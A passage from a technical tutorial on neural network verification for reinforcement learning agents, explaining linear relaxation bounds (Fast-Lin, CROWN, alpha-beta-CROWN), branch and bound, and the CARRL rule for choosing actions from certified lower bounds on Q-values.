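Weng and colleagues derived this result for one epsilon shared by all inputs. Everett and colleagues rederived it with a separate epsilon for each input, so an input that the agent knows exactly adds nothing to the last sum.

For other shapes, only the amount subtracted changes. It is calculated from the products of each coefficient and its own epsilon. For an L2 set, the amount is the square root of the sum of the squares of these products. For an L1 set, it is the largest of their absolute values, since an adversary with a fixed total does the most damage by putting it all on the most damaging input. In general, if the set limits the errors in the L_p norm, the amount is the dual norm of the products, which is the L_q norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

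The shape of the set also affects the limits l and u of the hidden units. In the worked network, s1 + s2 reaches 2 over the box but only 1.41 over a disc of radius 1. With the disc's narrower limits, Fast-Lin gives a1 a lower bound of 0.59. If we kept the box's limits for the ReLUs and used the disc only in the final step, the bound would stay at 0, because 1 − s1 has the same minimum over both sets. Everett and colleagues pass the box's limits into the network for every shape, and note that this can classify the ReLUs too cautiously when the set is not a box.

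### Limits for the hidden units

So far we have assumed that l and u are known for every ReLU. In the first hidden layer, each z is a linear function of the inputs, so the formula above gives its exact limits. For deeper layers, Weng and colleagues treat each hidden layer in turn as if it were the output layer. They run the backward substitution from the second layer to get its limits, use those to relax its ReLUs, and then repeat this for each later layer.

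IBP could supply these limits much more cheaply, but looser limits make more units unstable and place the lines further from the ReLU. Suppose the worked network had one more ReLU, in a second layer, with input h1 + h2 − 3.5. IBP puts this input between −3.5 and 0.5, so the unit counts as unstable. Backward substitution puts it between −4.5 and −0.5, so the unit is always off and drops out of the calculation without any error. (The input really lies between −3.5 and −1.5.)

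Computing these limits for the hidden units takes most of the time. For a network with m layers of n units each, a backward pass from one layer multiplies n-by-n matrices up to m times, and every layer needs its own pass. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, put the total at the order of m²·n³ operations. IBP needs on the order of m·n². Ignoring constant factors, backward substitution for four layers of 1,024 units takes about two thousand times as many operations as IBP's two passes.

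Bounding the Q-values of many actions takes little more computation than bounding one, because the bounds on the hidden units depend on the input set and not on the action. Once these bounds are known, each further action adds one row to the final backward pass. In Everett and colleagues' simulation, nearly all of the computation is shared across the robot's eleven headings.

CROWN-IBP is a compromise that uses IBP for the hidden limits and backward substitution only from the output. On the worked network it gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin, because the only hidden limits are those of the first layer, where IBP is exact. In the example with the extra unit, CROWN-IBP would have to relax a ReLU that Fast-Lin can remove.

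### CROWN and the choice of the lower line

Fast-Lin's parallel lower line is convenient, but any line α·z with a slope α between 0 and 1 is also sound, because it stays on or below the ReLU. CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses this freedom to choose the slope. Its backward substitution is the same as Fast-Lin's, except that the slope as well as the constant depends on the sign of the coefficient. The lower and upper bounds therefore need separate coefficients.

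The original CROWN sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. For a unit whose input lies between −1 and 9, Fast-Lin's slope is 0.9 and the area is 4.5. CROWN's slope of 1 makes the line coincide with the ReLU for positive inputs, which reduces the area to 0.5.

A smaller area for each unit doesn't always mean a tighter bound on the output. The worked network shows this when the limit for s1 is 0.2 and the limit for s2 is 1. Both ReLU inputs then lie between −1.2 and 1.2. With u equal to |l|, every slope gives the same area, but the bounds for a2 differ:

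| Lower slope α | Q_low, a1 | Q_low, a2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 (Fast-Lin) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 (CROWN's rule) | 1.6 | 1.45 |
| Exact worst case | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The slope does not affect the lower bound for a1, which uses only upper lines. For a2, a slope of 0 gives the exact worst-case value. But an agent using that slope would choose a2, even though a1 has the better exact worst case. CROWN's own rule gives a looser bound for a2, which would lead the agent to the better action, a1. This is a coincidence of the numbers in this example and does not justify loose bounds. Later versions of the method search for the best slope for each unit, as the next section explains.

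Researchers at ETH Zurich separately developed DeepPoly, which uses the same backward substitution, with one line above and one below each activation function. Current software treats the two methods as one algorithm.

Unlike Fast-Lin, CROWN is not restricted to ReLUs. It needs only one line above and one below the function over the interval from l to u. The sigmoid, tanh and arctan all curve upward for negative inputs and downward for positive ones, and the same recipe works for each:

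- If the interval is entirely positive, the upper line is a tangent at any point in it, and the lower line joins the two ends of the curve.
- If the interval is entirely negative, the roles are reversed.
- If it contains zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches the curve at some point on the positive side. The lower line starts at the right end and touches the curve on the negative side. If the point of contact would fall outside the interval, the line joins the two ends instead.

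The point of contact has no simple formula, so CROWN finds it with a binary search. For tanh between −2 and 2, the upper line touches the curve at about 0.77 and has a slope of about 0.58. Zhang and colleagues report that these functions add only about 20 percent to the computing time. Their framework also accepts parabolas in place of lines. Parabolas can follow the curve more closely, but the final minimisation then requires an iterative solver because it has no closed-form solution.

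### The dual network

Wong and Kolter derived the same kind of bound from the linear program. Every linear program that minimises a quantity has a dual, a second linear program that maximises one. Any solution that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a value no higher than the minimum of the original, so one such solution provides a sound lower bound without solving either problem to optimality.

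They showed that the permitted solutions of this dual take the form of a network that runs backward, much like the backpropagation pass used in training. For a lower bound on one action's Q-value it works as follows:

1. Start with −1 at that action's output and 0 at the others.
2. To pass a linear layer, multiply by the transpose of its weight matrix.
3. At a ReLU that is on, pass the value along unchanged. At one that is off, replace it with 0.
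4. At an unstable ReLU, multiply a positive value by u/(u − l) and a negative value by a free number α between 0 and 1.

Positive values here correspond to negative coefficients in Fast-Lin, because the pass starts from −1. Step 4 is therefore the rule that selects a line by the coefficient's sign, and α is the slope of CROWN's lower line. For a1 in the worked network, the value at each of the two ReLUs is 1 before step 4 and 0.5 after it, and the values at the inputs are 1 and 0. The dual's objective is 3, minus 1 for the input uncertainty and 1 for each of the two unstable ReLUs, which gives 0, the same Q_low as before.

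Wong and Kolter fix α at u/(u − l), which makes the whole backward pass linear. Weng and colleagues observed that, with this choice, the two methods calculate the layer bounds in exactly the same way, although one was derived from straight lines around a ReLU and the other from duality. Everett and colleagues cite a later unifying analysis which found that dual methods, polyhedral methods and linear outer bounds give very similar or identical results, so the choice among them depends mostly on computation. With one line above and one below each unit, none of these methods can give a higher lower bound than the linear program over the full triangles, whose value never exceeds Q_min.

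The dual view has the same computationally demanding part. Wong and Kolter's bounds for the hidden units require one pass through the network for every input and another for every unstable unit, which they say is the part of their method that scales worst. A robot with a dozen inputs needs only a dozen passes for its inputs, but the Pong agent needs 28,224, one for each pixel.

### Speed and tightness, then and now

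In 2018 Weng and colleagues tested Fast-Lin on image classifiers by searching for the largest epsilon at which it could still certify the classifier's decision. On networks with 20 units per layer, small enough for an exact solver, the average certified epsilon for L-infinity errors was 0.031 with two layers and 0.023 with three. The true values were 0.078 and 0.068, about two and a half to three times larger, but Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times faster than the exact solver. On a network with two layers of 1,024 units, a method based on linear programs certified an epsilon about 10 percent larger than Fast-Lin's, but took 20.8 seconds per image, compared with 0.16 seconds for Fast-Lin on a single processor core.

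For the larger networks no exact answer was available. The true value must lie between the certified epsilon and the smallest change with which an attack succeeded. On handwritten digits, that gap widened quickly as layers were added:

| Layers of 1,024 units | Certified epsilon | Smallest successful attack | Ratio | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.129 | 4 | 0.16 s |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.148 | 7 | 1.1 s |
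| 4 | 0.008 | 0.130 | 16 | 2.3 s |

The attacks needed changes of about the same size in all three networks, so most of the widening probably comes from the bounds, which accumulate error at every layer. This favours the small networks common in control, where a few layers are often enough. All the networks in the table were trained in the ordinary way, without methods that make networks easier to bound.

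CROWN raised the certified epsilon by 21 percent for the four-layer network and by 26 percent for a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, but took roughly twice as long as Fast-Lin in both cases. These gains are useful but small compared with the sixteenfold gap.

The usual tool for computing these bounds is auto_LiRPA, an open-source library for networks written in PyTorch, a common programming framework for neural networks. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the approach behind it. Earlier programs handled mainly simple layered networks and required new derivations for anything else. auto_LiRPA traces the network's calculation step by step, much as PyTorch does to find gradients, and derives the bounds automatically. It offers IBP, backward substitution as in CROWN and DeepPoly, and the mixture of the two.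 It also has a forward mode, which carries linear functions of the inputs from layer to layer and suits networks with few inputs.

The library also provides the linear bounds in α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the annual verification competition in 2025 and, according to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues in *Clip-and-Verify*, in every year from 2021 to 2024 as well. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list convolutional, recurrent and Transformer networks among those it supports, and note that it runs on graphics processors. These do the many matrix multiplications of a backward pass in parallel, so the single-core times from 2018 are a poor guide to how long an agent would need now. Everett and colleagues built CARRL on Fast-Lin but expected better methods to follow, and wrote that replacing Fast-Lin would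 be straightforward because the action rule uses only the resulting lower bounds.

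## Tightening a bound that is too loose

Methods that give tighter bounds than Fast-Lin take longer to run, and each removes only some of the error. In the worked network with an epsilon of 1, the exact range of Q(a1) is 1 to 3, and Fast-Lin gives 0 to 4. Choosing better slopes corrects the upper limit with little extra computation, but the lower limit, which the worst-case rule uses, is harder to correct.

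### Choosing better slopes

CROWN picks the slope of each lower line by a fixed rule. α-CROWN, a later version, treats the slopes as variables and searches for the values that give the tightest bound. The upper bound on Q(a1) replaces both ReLUs with their lower lines, α·z:

Q(a1) ≤ 3 − α·(s1 + s2) − α·(s1 − s2) = 3 − 2α·s1.

The right-hand side is highest at s1 = −1, where it equals 3 + 2α. CROWN's rule sets α to 1 here, which gives a bound of 5. Fast-Lin's slope of α = 0.5 gives 4, and α = 0 gives 3, which is exact.

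A larger network can have thousands of slopes, so α-CROWN finds them by gradient ascent:

1. Compute the bound by backward substitution with the current slopes.
2. Compute how much the bound would change with a small change in each slope.
3. Move each slope a little in the direction that tightens the bound, and reset any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end.
4. Repeat, keeping the best bound so far.

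Every slope in that range gives a sound bound, so the agent can stop after any step and use the current bound. The slopes in early layers also affect the limits l and u of later ReLUs. α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on this method, therefore optimises the hidden limits together with the final bound, as Kaulen and colleagues describe. In the earlier example with a limit of 0.2 for s1, the search would start from CROWN's 1.45 for a2 and could rise to the exact value of 1.7.

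Keeping the line sound while its slope changes is harder for functions other than the ReLU. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, fix a slope m and then shift the line up until it lies above the function f everywhere between l and u. The required shift is the maximum of f(x) − m·x on that interval. For tanh between −2 and 2 and a slope of 0.5, the maximum is at x = 0.88, so the upper line is 0.5·x + 0.27. For many functions, including tanh and the sigmoid, a formula gives the few points where the maximum can occur. For the rest, the method encloses the function once between two chains of straight segments and uses these chains during the search. In their experiments, the method verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as existing methods.

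Better slopes do not tighten Q_low of a1, because that bound uses only upper lines, and the line joining the two ends of a ReLU's graph is already the lowest straight line above it.

### What the full linear program can add

The full linear program uses all three sides of every ReLU's triangle at once, but its lower bound on Q(a1) is still 0. At s1 = 1, s2 = 0, both ReLUs receive 1 and output 1, while their triangles allow each to output 1.5. In the linear program, Q(a1) can therefore fall to 3 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. A better solver can't remove this error because it comes from the triangles.

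*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that this limit applies to a family of methods that includes Fast-Lin, CROWN and Wong and Kolter's dual network. It proves that the linear program and its dual have the same optimum, so when the limits on the hidden units are fixed, the best possible slopes give the same bound as the linear program.

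To find out how much this matters in practice, they solved the program exactly on classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. They had to solve two linear programs for each hidden unit, one for its lower limit and one for its upper limit, and then the final programs for the output. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time. For digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 units, the table gives the percentage of test images on which each method could not rule out an error within the box.

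| Training | Epsilon | Exact solver | Full linear program | Wong and Kolter's fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4 to 48.7 | 65.7 | 75.9 |
| Against attacks | 0.03 | 4.2 to 5.8 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 16.3 to 34.4 | 61.6 | 71.3 |
| For tight bounds | 0.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 18.3 |

The first three rows give ranges for the exact solver because it reached its one-hour limit on some images. The second row is the most informative because its range is narrow. At most 5.8 percent of the images are vulnerable, but the linear program leaves 10.0 percent in doubt, removing only about two fifths of the fast bound's excess. In the last row, the fast bound was already close, so there was little room for improvement.

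Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest epsilon that each method could certify, using ten images from each dataset. For digit classifiers trained normally or against attacks, the smallest successful attack was 1.5 to 5 times larger than the epsilon certified by the linear program. Weak attacks may explain part of that gap, but the exact results in the table show that they don't explain all of it.

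They list three sources of the remaining error: the relaxation treats the ReLUs in a layer separately, errors in early layers loosen the bounds on later layers, and every unstable ReLU adds its own error. The next two remedies address the first and third sources.

### Relaxing several units together

To improve on the triangle, a method has to use the relationship between several ReLUs. In the worked network we can do this by hand, because ReLU(z) equals half of z plus half of |z|. Adding the two units gives

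h1 + h2 = s1 + ½·(|s1 + s2| + |s1 − s2|).

The two absolute values always add up to twice the larger of |s1| and |s2|, so within the box their sum is at most 2. It follows that

h1 + h2 ≤ s1 + 1.

The two triangles together imply only h1 + h2 ≤ s1 + 2. With the new inequality, Q(a1) ≥ 2 − s1 ≥ 1, and the bound is exact. The inequality holds only because the two ReLU inputs cannot both be 2.

A multi-neuron relaxation is a linear inequality that involves several ReLUs. A cutting plane, or cut, is such an inequality added to an existing relaxation to exclude combinations of values that cannot occur. α,β-CROWN includes two methods that add cuts. The useful inequalities are hard to find because there are so many candidates. A layer with 100 unstable ReLUs has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

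Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute joint inequalities for only a small group of units and use ordinary relaxations for the rest. They select the group with rules that verifiers already use to decide which ReLU to split, since these rules are designed to find units with damaging relaxation errors. They added the method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on fully connected digit classifiers. With the method, Marabou solved 49 percent more queries in 17 percent less time. The comparison covers only tightening methods within Marabou, so it doesn't show how the approach would rank against α,β-CROWN.

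For L2 input sets, a method can also tighten the bound by describing the inputs of a whole layer more accurately. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, point out that the box around a ball in n dimensions reaches √n times as far from the centre as the ball does. An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, used axis-aligned ellipsoids. But multiplying by a weight matrix usually tilts an ellipsoid, and an axis-aligned ellipsoid that encloses the tilted one can be much larger. The new method keeps the tilted shape by applying the weight matrix exactly to the previous layer's set, then looks for a linear bound that holds over the result.

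For the disc of radius 1, Fast-Lin gave a1 a lower bound of 0.59. The two ReLU inputs fill a disc of radius √2, where |s1 + s2| + |s1 − s2| is again at most 2, so a bound that uses this disc gives the exact value, 1. The earlier upright version would be enough here, because a circle has no tilt.

On larger networks the gains are substantial. One of Chiu and colleagues' tests used a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against attacks, with an L2 radius of 32/255. Attacks failed on 63.5 percent of the images, so no sound method could certify more than that:

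| Method | Images certified | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 0.5% | 2.5 s |
| β-CROWN, which splits into cases | 12.5% | 122 s |
| Affine-image method | 39.5% | 25 s |
| Affine-image method with splitting | 49% | 49 s |

They describe extensions to other shapes but focus on L2 sets, so these gains may not carry over to the box-shaped sets that suit most sensors. The computation times are also far too long for a control step, although a controller's network would usually be much smaller.

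### Splitting into cases

Any relaxation improves if the region it covers gets smaller. We can divide the input set into pieces, bound the Q-value on each piece, and take the lowest of these bounds as Q_low for the whole set. The pieces can be smaller boxes, or they can be cases in which a particular ReLU is on or off. The results for a1 with Fast-Lin are:

| Split | Bounds on the pieces | Q_low, a1 |
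|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| At s2 = 0 | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 |
| At s1 = 0 | 1/3 (right), 5/3 (left) | 1/3 |
| At s1 = 0 and s2 = 0 | 1/2, 1/2 (right), 2, 2 (left) | 1/2 |
| h1 on or off | 0 (on), 1 (off) | 0 |
| h1 and h2 on or off | 1, 1, 1, 3 | 1 |

In the upper half of the box, for example, s1 + s2 lies between −1 and 2 and s1 − s2 lies between −2 and 1. With these limits, the upper lines give h1 + h2 ≤ s1 + s2/3 + 4/3, which is at most 8/3, so Q(a1) is at least 1/3.

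Splitting h1 alone does not improve the bound, because when h1 is on, the relaxation of h2 still allows Q(a1) to reach 0 at the corner s1 = 1, s2 = 1. Splitting h2 as well removes the need for any relaxation, so the bound becomes exact. Splitting the inputs instead improves the bound more steadily but never makes it exact. With squares of side d, the bound is 1 − d/2, because one of the diagonals always passes through the square at the worst corner.

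### Branch and bound

Some pieces need no further work. In the split at s1 = 0, the left half has a bound of 5/3. Running the network at s1 = 1, s2 = 0 gives Q(a1) = 1, so the lowest value cannot be in the left half. Branch and bound uses such comparisons to avoid most of the splitting:

1. Bound the Q-value over the whole input set and put the set on a list.
2. Run the network at a few promising states and remember the lowest Q-value found. Q_min cannot be higher than this value.
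3. Take the piece with the lowest bound off the list, split it, and bound both parts.
4. Put the parts back on the list, except any part with a bound above the lowest Q-value found.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the lowest bound on the list equals the lowest Q-value found, or time runs out.

After each complete round, the lowest bound on the list is a sound Q_low for the whole set. A verifier that only has to show that a Q-value stays above a threshold can also discard every part whose bound is above that threshold.

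The number of pieces can grow exponentially, so the choice of split matters. Splitting inputs works well when there are only a few, but for networks with many inputs, verifiers usually split ReLUs. The ReLU with the widest input range isn't always the best one to split, as an example in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) shows. One ReLU's input lies between −2 and 18, another's lies between −4 and 4, and both affect the output equally. At the state where the bound is lowest, their inputs are 8 and 0. The first ReLU's upper line is too high by 1 there and the second's is too high by 2, so the ReLU with the narrower range loosens the bound more.

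Li and colleagues therefore measure the errors at the worst corner of the box, where the lower bound is lowest. Finding this corner takes no extra computation, because the signs of the final coefficients identify it. In the worked network, Fast-Lin's lower bound for a1 is 1 − s1, which is lowest along the right-hand edge, and Li and colleagues break the tie by choosing the corner s1 = 1, s2 = −1. The upper line for h1 is too high by 1 at that corner and the line for h2 is exact, so the method splits h1 first. If h1 is on, the new worst corner is s1 = 1, s2 = 1, and the error there comes entirely from h2. Li and colleagues report smaller search trees and shorter running times than with established splitting rules.

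Another way to save work is to remove the parts of a box where the current bound is already good enough. Zhou and colleagues call this clipping. Suppose we want to show that Q(a1) stays above 0.5. The bound 1 − s1 already proves this wherever s1 is below 0.5, so only the strip from s1 = 0.5 to s1 = 1 remains. Both ReLU inputs are at least −0.5 in the strip, and Fast-Lin with these narrower limits gives a lower bound of 0.6, which completes the proof without splitting the box. Kaulen and colleagues report that clipping cut both the problem size and the total running time by more than half when α,β-CROWN checked the stability of neural network controllers.

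### How β-CROWN uses the split conditions

Splitting a ReLU adds a condition such as s1 + s2 ≥ 0, which cuts the box diagonally. The formula for minimising a linear function over a box cannot use this condition. Ignoring it is sound but can loosen the bound. For example, if h1 is on and h2 is off, then Q(a2) = 2 + 0.25·(s1 + s2). Its lowest value over the whole box is 1.5, at s1 = s2 = −1, but h1 is off at that state.

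A linear programming solver could handle the condition, but such solvers usually run on ordinary processors and would slow down a verifier that bounds thousands of pieces in parallel on a graphics processor. β-CROWN instead builds the condition into the linear function. Since s1 + s2 is never negative in this case, subtracting a non-negative multiple of it gives another sound lower bound:

Q(a2) ≥ 2 + 0.25·(s1 + s2) − β·(s1 + s2), for any β ≥ 0.

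With β = 0.25 the two terms cancel, and the bound rises from 1.5 to the exact 2 for this case. For a ReLU that is off, the method adds the multiple instead of subtracting it. Each split ReLU has its own β, and gradient ascent adjusts these β values together with the slopes. Any non-negative β values give a sound bound, so this search can also stop early. If the conditions for a case contradict each other, the β values can raise its bound without limit, and the verifier can discard the case.

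In Chiu and colleagues' version, each new piece starts from the multipliers that were best for the piece it came from, so a few steps of gradient ascent are enough. This helps because a search may involve thousands of pieces that differ by a single condition.

### What probabilistic tightening gives up

Much of the looseness comes from the hidden limits l and u, so narrower limits would tighten every bound computed from them. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) estimates these limits by sampling. The method runs the network on random states from the input set, records the lowest and highest input to each ReLU, and uses these values in the linear relaxation. In the paper's tests, it certified an epsilon up to 3.62 times larger than methods with strict guarantees did, with at least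 99 percent confidence.

That confidence has a different meaning from certainty about every state. With 459 samples, there is a 99 percent chance that at most 1 percent of the input set lies above the highest sampled value. But the remaining 1 percent may contain the worst case. In the worked network, s1 − s2 can reach 2, but it exceeds 1.72 in only 1 percent of the box. If sampling puts the limits for both ReLUs at −1.72 and 1.72, Fast-Lin's lower bound for a2 becomes 1.54. This is above the exact worst case of 1.5, so the bound is wrong near one corner. (In practice, nobody would need to sample the first layer, because its exact limits are easy to calculate.)

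The problem can grow with the number of inputs. If a ReLU receives the sum of 100 independent inputs, each between −1 and 1, that sum can be as large as 100. But 459 uniform random samples of all 100 inputs will rarely include a sum above 25, because positive and negative inputs mostly cancel. An attacker who controls the inputs could set them all to 1 and reach 100.

Marzari and colleagues note that the basic sampling result doesn't limit how badly the rare states can violate the bound. They use two results from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually high and low values, to estimate how far the true extreme may lie beyond the sampled one. They present the method as a complement to strict verification, for cases where a verifier can't give an answer. It is easier to justify for random sensor noise than for an attacker. Even for noise, the sampled states should follow the distribution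 of the real errors. The resulting failure probability also adds to any that the designer accepted when choosing epsilon.

### What current verifiers can do

Kaulen and colleagues observed in 2025 that the best tools in VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, were converging on branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors. That year's winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 queries on the 16 benchmarks of the main track, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples to 1,082. The runner-up, NeuralSAT, settled 2,437.

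α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, against twelve other tools, as Ladner and colleagues report. Second place went to Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. It combines most of the techniques above, including optimised slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor. A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple finished ninth. It searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN and then α-CROWN, and gives up if neither succeeds. It finished ahead of four other tools without splitting anything.

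The 2026 competition had 3,618 queries on 553 networks. The sizes and time limits varied widely:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Average time limit per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 6 | 275 | about 30 s |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | about 90 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | about 100 s |
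| VGGNet16 image classifier | 150,000 | 138 million | 1,200 s |

These limits are hundreds of times longer than a typical control step, even for the small networks in the first three rows. But the queries are often harder than the ones an agent faces. One benchmark excludes every query that a simple CROWN-like method could verify. Queries in other benchmarks cover a controller's whole range of states, whereas an agent needs a bound only for the small box around its current observation.

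The competition also ran on cloud servers, and most of the leading tools used a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. In 2025, α,β-CROWN needed about six seconds to start. A robot could avoid that delay by keeping the program running between decisions, but it might not have comparable hardware.

### Whether tightening is worth the time

An agent needs a tighter bound only if it could change the agent's choice of action. The agent can often rule this out by running the network once. With an epsilon of 1, the initial lower bounds are 0 for a1 and 1.5 for a2, and Fast-Lin's worst corner for a1 is s1 = 1, s2 = −1. Running the network there gives Q(a1) = 1, so the exact worst case for a1 is at most 1. Since a2 is guaranteed at least 1.5, the agent would still choose a2 however much it tightened the bound for a1.

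With an epsilon of 0.5, Fast-Lin's lower bounds of 1.5 for a1 and 1.75 for a2 wrongly favoured a2. The same check gives an actual Q-value of 2 at the worst corner for a1, so tightening could change the choice and raise the guaranteed value by up to 0.25. Splitting both ReLUs raises it by the full 0.25, and the agent would switch to a1.

The same check works for any number of actions:

1. Compute a cheap Q_low for every action and find the highest.
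2. Run the network at each other action's worst corner and note that action's Q-value there. This is an upper limit on its exact worst case.
3. Drop every action whose upper limit is no higher than the highest Q_low. If only the leading action remains, take it.
4. Otherwise, subtract the highest Q_low from the highest upper limit among the other actions. This is the most that the guaranteed value could gain from switching to one of them.
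5. If that gain is worth a delay, tighten the bounds for the remaining actions until the control step's time limit.

Tightening a bound for the leading action would not change the choice by itself, but it could shorten step 5 by ruling out some competing actions. The check may often end at step 3. In the experiments in a later section, even solving the linear program rarely changed the chosen action.

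The time limit restricts which remedies are possible. If one bound computation takes 2 ms and the agent has 50 ms, it can run at most 25 in sequence, and fewer if each also needs a gradient. When an action's lower bound depends on the slopes, optimising them is a reasonable first use of that time. The lower bound for a1 does not depend on them, so all the time should go to splitting.

A controller with few inputs can also use a fixed set of splits. Halving the range of each of six uncertain inputs gives 64 smaller boxes, which a graphics processor can bound together in one batch. Unlike a full branch-and-bound search, this takes nearly the same time at every step. Twelve inputs would give 4,096 boxes, so it would be better to split only those with the largest effect on the bound. If the agent still runs out of time at many steps, the designer can train the network so that its quickly computed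 bounds are already tight, as described in a later section.

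## Choosing an action from the lower bounds

Once an agent has a lower bound for every action, it can apply the worst-case rule. Lütjens and colleagues introduced this rule for Q-networks in 2019 as Certified Adversarially-Robust Reinforcement Learning (CARRL). Everett and colleagues later proved three claims about the rule's choices, including a limit on how much Q-value a choice can lose.

### The CARRL procedure

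CARRL does not change how the Q-network learns. The agent trains in the ordinary way on uncorrupted states, and CARRL replaces only the rule for choosing an action afterwards. At each control step, the agent does the following:

1. Read the observed state and place the input set around it.
2. Compute Q_low and Q_up for every action.
3. Take the action with the highest Q_low.
4. Report a suboptimality certificate, which is the highest Q_up of any action minus the Q_low of the chosen one.

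In the worked network with an epsilon of 1, Fast-Lin bounds the Q-value of a1 between 0 and 4 and that of a2 between 1.5 and 2.5. The agent takes a2 because its lower bound is higher, and reports a certificate of 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. With an epsilon of 0, each action's lower and upper bounds equal its Q-value at the observed state, so CARRL makes the same choice as the nominal rule.

Everett and colleagues distinguish the epsilon that the agent assumes from the attacker's actual limit. The assumed epsilon controls how cautious the agent is, and a designer can tune it for reward, but the guarantees below hold only if the input set contains the true state.

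The certificate measures how good a decision is, but it doesn't mean that the agent has found the best action for the true state. More computing time wouldn't help the agent find it, because the observation doesn't contain enough information.

### When the rule avoids a bad action

The first claim is that the exact worst-case rule never takes an action a1 if a1's Q-value is q or less at some state in the input set and another action's Q-value is above q at every state in the set. This holds because a1's Q_min is at most q and the other action's Q_min is above q. The nominal rule can still take a1, since it considers only the observed state.

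Everett and colleagues state this claim for exact worst cases, which CARRL does not compute. A version for computed bounds needs a stronger condition, namely that the other action's Q_low is above q. Since a1's Q_low is never above its Q_min, we then have

Q_low(a1) ≤ Q_min(a1) ≤ q < Q_low(other action),

so CARRL does not take a1. In the worked network, a1 is worth 1 at s1 = 1, s2 = 0, and a2 has a Q_low of 1.5. CARRL therefore avoids a1 however loose the bound for a1 is. The bound that has to be tight is the one for the alternative.

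### When loose bounds change the choice

In the second claim, Everett and colleagues state that CARRL and the exact worst-case rule agree if Q_low = g(Q_min) for every action, where g is a "strictly monotonic" function. This must mean strictly increasing, because g(x) = −x is also strictly monotonic but reverses the ranking. It would turn the exact worst cases of 1 and 1.5 into −1 and −1.5, which are both sound lower bounds.

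An increasing g preserves the ranking of all the actions, but the agent only needs the action with the highest exact worst-case value, Q_min, to also have the highest Q_low. This always happens when the looseness of that action's bound, Q_min − Q_low, is smaller than its lead over the next-highest Q_min, because every action's Q_low is at most its Q_min. An agent usually can't check this condition directly, but it can check whether any ReLU is unstable. If none is, Fast-Lin's bounds are exact and the two rules agree.

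The condition fails if we replace a2 in the worked network with an action worth 0.5 at every state. The exact worst case for a1 is 1, so a1 is better at every state in the box. But Fast-Lin gives a1 a Q_low of 0, so CARRL chooses the constant action. The bound for a1 is too low by 1, which is more than its lead of 0.5. The nominal rule chooses a1, which is right whatever the true state is, so adding a sound bound makes the agent's decision worse.

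The guaranteed value that the agent loses in this way has a limit. Call the action with the best exact worst case "best" and the one that CARRL takes "chosen". Then

Q_min(chosen) ≥ Q_low(chosen) ≥ Q_low(best),

so the chosen action's worst case falls short of the best one by at most the looseness of the best action's bound. In this example, the shortfall is 0.5 and the limit is 1. The check from the previous section, which runs the network at a1's worst corner, would also reveal the problem. It finds a value of 1 there, above the 0.5 guaranteed by the constant action, so a tighter bound could change the choice.

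### The suboptimality certificate

The third claim compares the chosen action with the one that the agent would take if it knew the true state. Write s for the true state, "top" for the action with the highest Q-value there, and "chosen" for the action that CARRL takes. Then

0 ≤ Q(s, top) − Q(s, chosen) ≤ (highest Q_up of any action) − Q_low(chosen).

The left-hand inequality holds because no action has a higher Q-value at s than the top one. For the right-hand inequality, Q(s, top) is at most the top action's Q_up, which is at most the highest Q_up over all actions. Q(s, chosen) is at least the chosen action's Q_low. Subtracting this lower bound from the upper bound on Q(s, top) gives the result. The proof requires only that the bounds are sound and that s lies in the input set, so the bounds don't have to be tight.

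The proof also does not depend on how the agent picked its action, so an agent can report the same kind of certificate for the nominal choice or for an action that a human operator selects. The highest Q_up is the same whichever action the agent takes, so the action with the highest Q_low has the smallest certificate. CARRL therefore minimises this limit on the loss as well as maximising the guaranteed value.

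The certificate bounds the loss measured in the network's Q-values, which can differ from real returns, as a later section discusses. It can also be very loose. In the worked network, the largest possible loss is 1, but the certificate is 2.5, partly because it uses a Q_up of 4 for a1, whose Q-value never exceeds 3. Optimising the slopes lowers that Q_up to 3 and the certificate to 1.5.

### Bounding the difference between two actions

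The remaining excess comes from comparing Q-values at different states. Action a1 is worth 3 only in the left-hand part of the square, where a2 is worth 2. The value of a2 falls to 1.5 only at the corner s1 = 1, s2 = −1, where a1 is worth 1. A certificate of 1.5 allows for both extremes at once, but the true state can produce at most one of them.

The remedy is to subtract the two outputs before computing any bound, as Gowal and colleagues did for classifiers. In the worked network,

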